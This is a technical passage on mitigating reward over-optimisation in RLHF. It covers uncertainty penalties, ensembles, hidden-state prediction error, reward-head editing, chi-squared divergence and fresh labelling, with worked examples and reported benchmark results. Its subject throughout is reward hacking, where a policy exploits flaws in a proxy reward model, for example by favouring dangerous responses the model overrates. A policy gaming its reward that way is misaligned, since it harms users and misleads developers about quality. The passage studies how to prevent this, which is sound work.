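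Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so $P_\eta$ should measure the uncertainty in a response's lead over some fixed baseline. Take the linear head from before, fitted to 9,999 comparisons that varied helpfulness and one that varied danger. With the safe response as the baseline and $\kappa=1$:

| Response | True reward | Fitted score | $P_\eta$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
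| Safe, $h=2$, $g=0$ | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| More helpful, $h=3$, $g=0$ | 3 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 2.99 |
| Dangerous, $h=3$, $g=1$ | −2 | 2.60 | 0.71 | 1.89 |

The correction hardly affects the more helpful response, because thousands of comparisons varied helpfulness, but it puts the dangerous response below the safe one. It also works if the filter misses nothing. The fitted score is then 3 and $P_\eta$ is 1, so any $\kappa$ above 1 is enough. So subtracting the power function can protect against an error of omission, which the norm penalty cannot. But the right value of $\kappa$ depends on the norm of the true reward, which nobody knows.

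The power function also doesn't indicate whether people would like the unfamiliar feature. If $g$ measured a new kind of insight and the true reward were $h+5g$, the correction would lower the score of the best response by the same amount.

A worse problem arises if the features miss the difference that matters, for example if the hidden state records how helpful an answer is but not whether it is dangerous. The dangerous response then has the same features as the more helpful one, so it gets a fitted score of 3 and a $P_\eta$ of 0.01, and no value of $\kappa$ can separate the two.

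### Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated a similar uncertainty for reward models that they had fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They used a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the centre of a normal distribution and sets its covariance from the curvature of the training objective. For a linear head, the resulting variance of a score is

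$$\Lambda(x) = \phi^\top\Big(\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)\,z_iz_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\phi.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the squared power function with a weight on each comparison. A comparison with a fitted lead of 0 has a weight of 0.25, and one with a fitted lead of 4 has a weight of 0.018. For a whole network, the gradient with respect to the trained parameters replaces $\phi$, so the kernel is a neural tangent kernel measured after training.

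Yang and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and selected among them with a 70-million-parameter proxy. With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance reduced this over-optimisation considerably, and the variance perhaps worked slightly better.

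An ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same data, gives another estimate of uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. Across four test sets, the median variance of a good response's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, while the median variance of its lead over a bad response was only between 0.01 and 1.4. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect how responses are ranked.

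This affects the choice between subtracting the standard deviation and subtracting the variance. Suppose the models' general levels have a variance of 4, and an unfamiliar response adds an independent variance of 1. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.24, so subtracting it lowers the unfamiliar response's score by only 0.24 more than a familiar one's. Subtracting the variance lowers it by 1 more.

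Ensembles can also miss errors of omission. If developers fit every member to the same filtered comparisons with a norm penalty, and train each to the minimum, all members give danger zero weight and give the dangerous response the same score. Members that keep random weights from their initialisation make errors of commission instead, and give it different scores. That disagreement serves as a warning, which a norm penalty would remove.

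### Predicting the reward model's hidden states

Yu and colleagues, whose model of best-of-N appeared earlier, use a single reward model and measure how unfamiliar a response is. They call their method caution. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden state at one of its layers, using typical responses as training data. At selection time, its squared prediction error $\alpha(x,y)$ reduces the score:

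$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

The prediction should be accurate for responses like those in training and poor for others. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues put the reward model's score and the prediction error on the same scale and varied the weight between them, from the score alone to the error alone.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 responses to each problem, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The predictor trained only on Llama's own responses to training problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, therefore tested it on unfamiliar problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy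 at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Adding the prediction error reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones Yu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the reward model. They attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on problems much harder than those it was trained on. The figures for BigBench-Hard support this explanation. There, the response the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong, so giving that score any weight made the results worse.

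Besides limiting this harm, selection by prediction error improved on ordinary responses to BigBench-Hard. It reached 22.9% accuracy, while an ordinary response was right at most about 17% of the time, since the highest accuracies include the case of a single sample. Formatting may explain part of the improvement. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, which only one of the two examples that Yu and colleagues analyse follows. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the correction moved it to 996th. On another, the correction moved a correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and that the prediction error at least filters out badly formatted ones. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry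 over to tasks without a fixed format.

When the predictor learned to match a random network's features instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the standard method. A more powerful predictor reproduced the hidden states more accurately but selected worse responses. Yu and colleagues suggest that it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer flagged them.

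The predictor learns from the policy's ordinary output, so its error measures how far a response is from that output. The power function instead measures distance from the comparisons that trained the reward model. If the policy often apologises and the reward model overrates apologies, the predictor's error on them will be small and the correction will leave their scores almost unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee in their linear model of best-of-N, where the fitted reward agrees with the true one on a subspace $V$ and has stray weights outside it. If $\lambda$ is at least the length of the stray weights and $\alpha$ measures the length of a response's component outside $V$, then the expected shortfall from the best available response is at most $\lambda$ times the average length of that component. Unlike the shortfall of ordinary best-of-N, this bound does not grow with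 $N$. The paper's value for the average length is correct only when the component varies along a single direction.

In the earlier example, the true reward had standard deviation 1, and a stray weight of 2 applied to one independent feature with the same standard deviation. With $\lambda=2$, the correction exactly cancels the bonus when the stray feature is positive and lowers the score further when it is negative. The selected response is at least as good as the best response in the half where the stray feature is positive. At $N=1{,}000$, the expected shortfall is at most about 0.2, compared with 1.79 without the correction.

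The guarantee depends on that model's assumptions: linear rewards, normally distributed features and no errors of omission. In the dangerous-response example, which involves an error of omission, the ranking changes only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1, and this can't be determined from the fitted weights.

### Weighting the policy constraint by uncertainty

Developers can also leave the scores alone and restrict the policy most where the scores are least certain. Banerjee and colleagues treat each fitted score as the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of these errors and $d=\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the change in the policy's probabilities. The error in the estimated gain from this change has variance $d^\top C d$. They prove that, among all quadratic limits on $d$, limiting this variance minimises the chance that the new policy is worse than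 the reference policy. The result covers only changes small enough that no response's probability reaches zero.

The practical version assumes independent errors and replaces the reward with

$$S(y) = \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)},$$

where $\sigma^2(y)$ is the estimated variance of the score and $c$ is the average score for the prompt, weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. A very uncertain response gets a value close to zero. Its probability therefore stays near its reference value, whereas subtracting a large variance would push it towards zero.

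The constant $c$ is essential with comparison data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives an optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, which has no such constant. With $\beta=1$, two responses with scores of 1 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4 have exponents of 1 and 0.5, which favour the first response. If we subtract 2 from both scores, the exponents become −1 and 0, which favour the second, even though both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well.

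In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using the variance of twenty reward models and a separate gold model as the true reward. They estimated the probability that the trained policy would do worse than its reference, for several limits on how far it could move:

| Policy and limit | Ordinary PPO | 0.1 × variance subtracted | Divided by variance |
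|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, tightest | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Pythia 1.4B, loosest | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tightest | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, loosest | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

Subtracting the variance made almost no difference here, unlike in the best-of-N experiments of Yang and colleagues. Subtracting a larger multiple of it might have helped, but in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations with 50 to 500 responses, raising the multiple from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from under 20% to between 26% and 33%. Those simulations draw the variances independently of the true rewards, so the subtracted term carries no information about quality.

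The theorem assumes the reward model's errors are random noise that averages to zero. Errors from omission don't average out, because every model fitted to the filtered data undervalues safety in the same way. The method can protect against these errors only if the estimated variance happens to be high for dangerous responses.

### Editing the reward head

Developers who already know how a reward model fails can change its weights directly. Liu and colleagues, as described earlier, do this with pairs of good and flawed responses. If $P$ projects onto the directions that lead from good to flawed, the edited head is

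$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - a P\theta.$$

With $a=1$ the edit removes the component along the flaw, and with larger values, such as those Liu and colleagues chose, it reverses it. Suppose a head has a stray weight of +2 on danger. With $a=1$ the new weight is 0, so the head ignores danger instead of rewarding it, and the dangerous response still scores 3 against 2 for the safe one. With $a=2.5$ the new weight is −3, and the dangerous response scores 0. The edit doesn't help a norm-penalised head whose weight on danger is already 0, because it only subtracts a multiple of that weight.

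The test pairs came mostly from law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added one flaw to each to make the bad one. One reward model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flaw was a lack of caveats. On the kinds of flaw that Liu and colleagues targeted, editing improved accuracy by 13.7 percentage points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods that used the same examples.

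Effects on other flaws were mixed. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy improved for all eight reward models, but their results table shows small declines for three of them, the largest about 1.9 points. They did not test the edited models in reinforcement learning or best-of-N, where a policy could exploit flaws that the examples did not include.

### Replacing KL with a chi-squared divergence

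The KL penalty lets a policy make a very rare response much more common at little cost. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2\right],$$

grows much faster in this case. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 from the earlier section is $\log(1+\chi^2)$.) Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

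$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[e] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\,\mathrm{sd}_{\text{ref}}(e).$$

A limit on chi-squared therefore lets us bound the average error under the new policy using the squared error under the reference policy. A limit on KL does not, because the corresponding inequality requires the average of an exponential of the error, which rare but large errors can dominate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this inequality to reward errors.

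For example, suppose a reward model is right about every response except one, which it overrates by 100 points. If the reference policy gives that response a probability of one in a million, the model's root-mean-square error under that policy is 0.1. Under a new policy that gives the response a 1% probability, the average error is 1 point. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the bound is $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$, which matches the actual error.

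Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a method on this idea. They define a usable proxy as one with a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward under a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the base policy earns. To see how chi-squared helps, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then $c$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated part with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Applying the inequality to the uncorrelated part gives

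$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \frac1c\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the true reward must improve if the proxy gains more than $0.44\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the states a policy visits as well as its actions, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. A car that turns slightly more often may end up on another road. For a language model that writes a single response, we can treat the whole response as one action, so the distinction between states and actions disappears. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, they found that their method prevented reward hacking while improving on the base policy. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the size of the penalty and often gave a higher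 true reward.

To set the penalty, developers need the correlation $c$, and ordinary samples may give a misleading estimate of it. In the example with one overrated response, 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of missing that response. If they do miss it, the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also argues that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and has no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. It proposes optimising against the whole set of proxies with that correlation.

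### The cost of caution

The chi-squared penalty does not depend on how similar responses are or on what labellers have judged. A response that the reference policy rarely gives gets the same penalty whether it is brilliant or dangerous. The method is therefore most useful when the reference policy already gives good responses fairly often. Yu and colleagues similarly consider best-of-N with a chi-squared penalty too conservative to make full use of extra samples. Their method is more selective, but it also penalises good answers that look unusual.

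*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* found that a pessimistic method can do worse than ordinary PPO. The method trained the policy for the worst reward function within a fixed distance of the fitted one. Its highest gold reward was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO. The paper's preferred method instead minimises regret, the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same possible reward function, and it reached 1.43.

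A policy that minimises regret hedges among the highest-scoring responses. If three responses score 2, 1.5 and 0 and the total allowed change in their scores is 1, this policy gives them probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The allowed change is the same whichever response it falls on, so the method does not account for which scores the labels support. In the dangerous-response example, with scores of 3 and 2 and the same allowance, it would choose the dangerous response every time.

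### Labelling the policy's own responses

New comparisons between the policy's current responses add functions to the span of the data where the optimiser has found high scores. Suppose the policy trained on filtered data starts to produce the dangerous response, and labellers prefer the safe one. If the weight on helpfulness stays at 1 and the penalty is the same as in the earlier example with one comparison about danger, one such label gives danger a weight of −0.60, two give −1.00 and three give −1.29. The two responses tie after the second label, and the safe one leads after the third. Hybrid preference optimisation gets no such correction because its fresh samples are unlabelled.

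Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to reuse old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) repeatedly refits the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. This needs no new labels or samples. In experiments on summarisation and chat, it produced more accurate reward models and better policies than standard methods. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also updates the reward model in small, repeated steps during training, using information from the policy.

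Reweighting helps most when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. In the warmth example, the true reward $x-x^2/6$ rises until $x=3$ and then falls, so a linear model needs a positive slope for cool responses and a negative one for very warm ones. Weighting the comparisons towards the policy's own range would give the model the right slope there, if the data included such comparisons. With 50,000 comparisons between independent samples from the reference policy, the expected number in which both responses are warmer than 3 is only 0.09. Reweighting cannot help with the dangerous response, because the filter removed it from the data completely.

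New labels alone are not enough if the features do not capture the relevant difference between responses. For example, if the hidden state does not encode danger, training a linear head on a label against a dangerous response penalises helpfulness instead, which lowers the scores of good answers too. Training the whole network on the new labels can create the missing feature, but corrections that keep the features fixed cannot.
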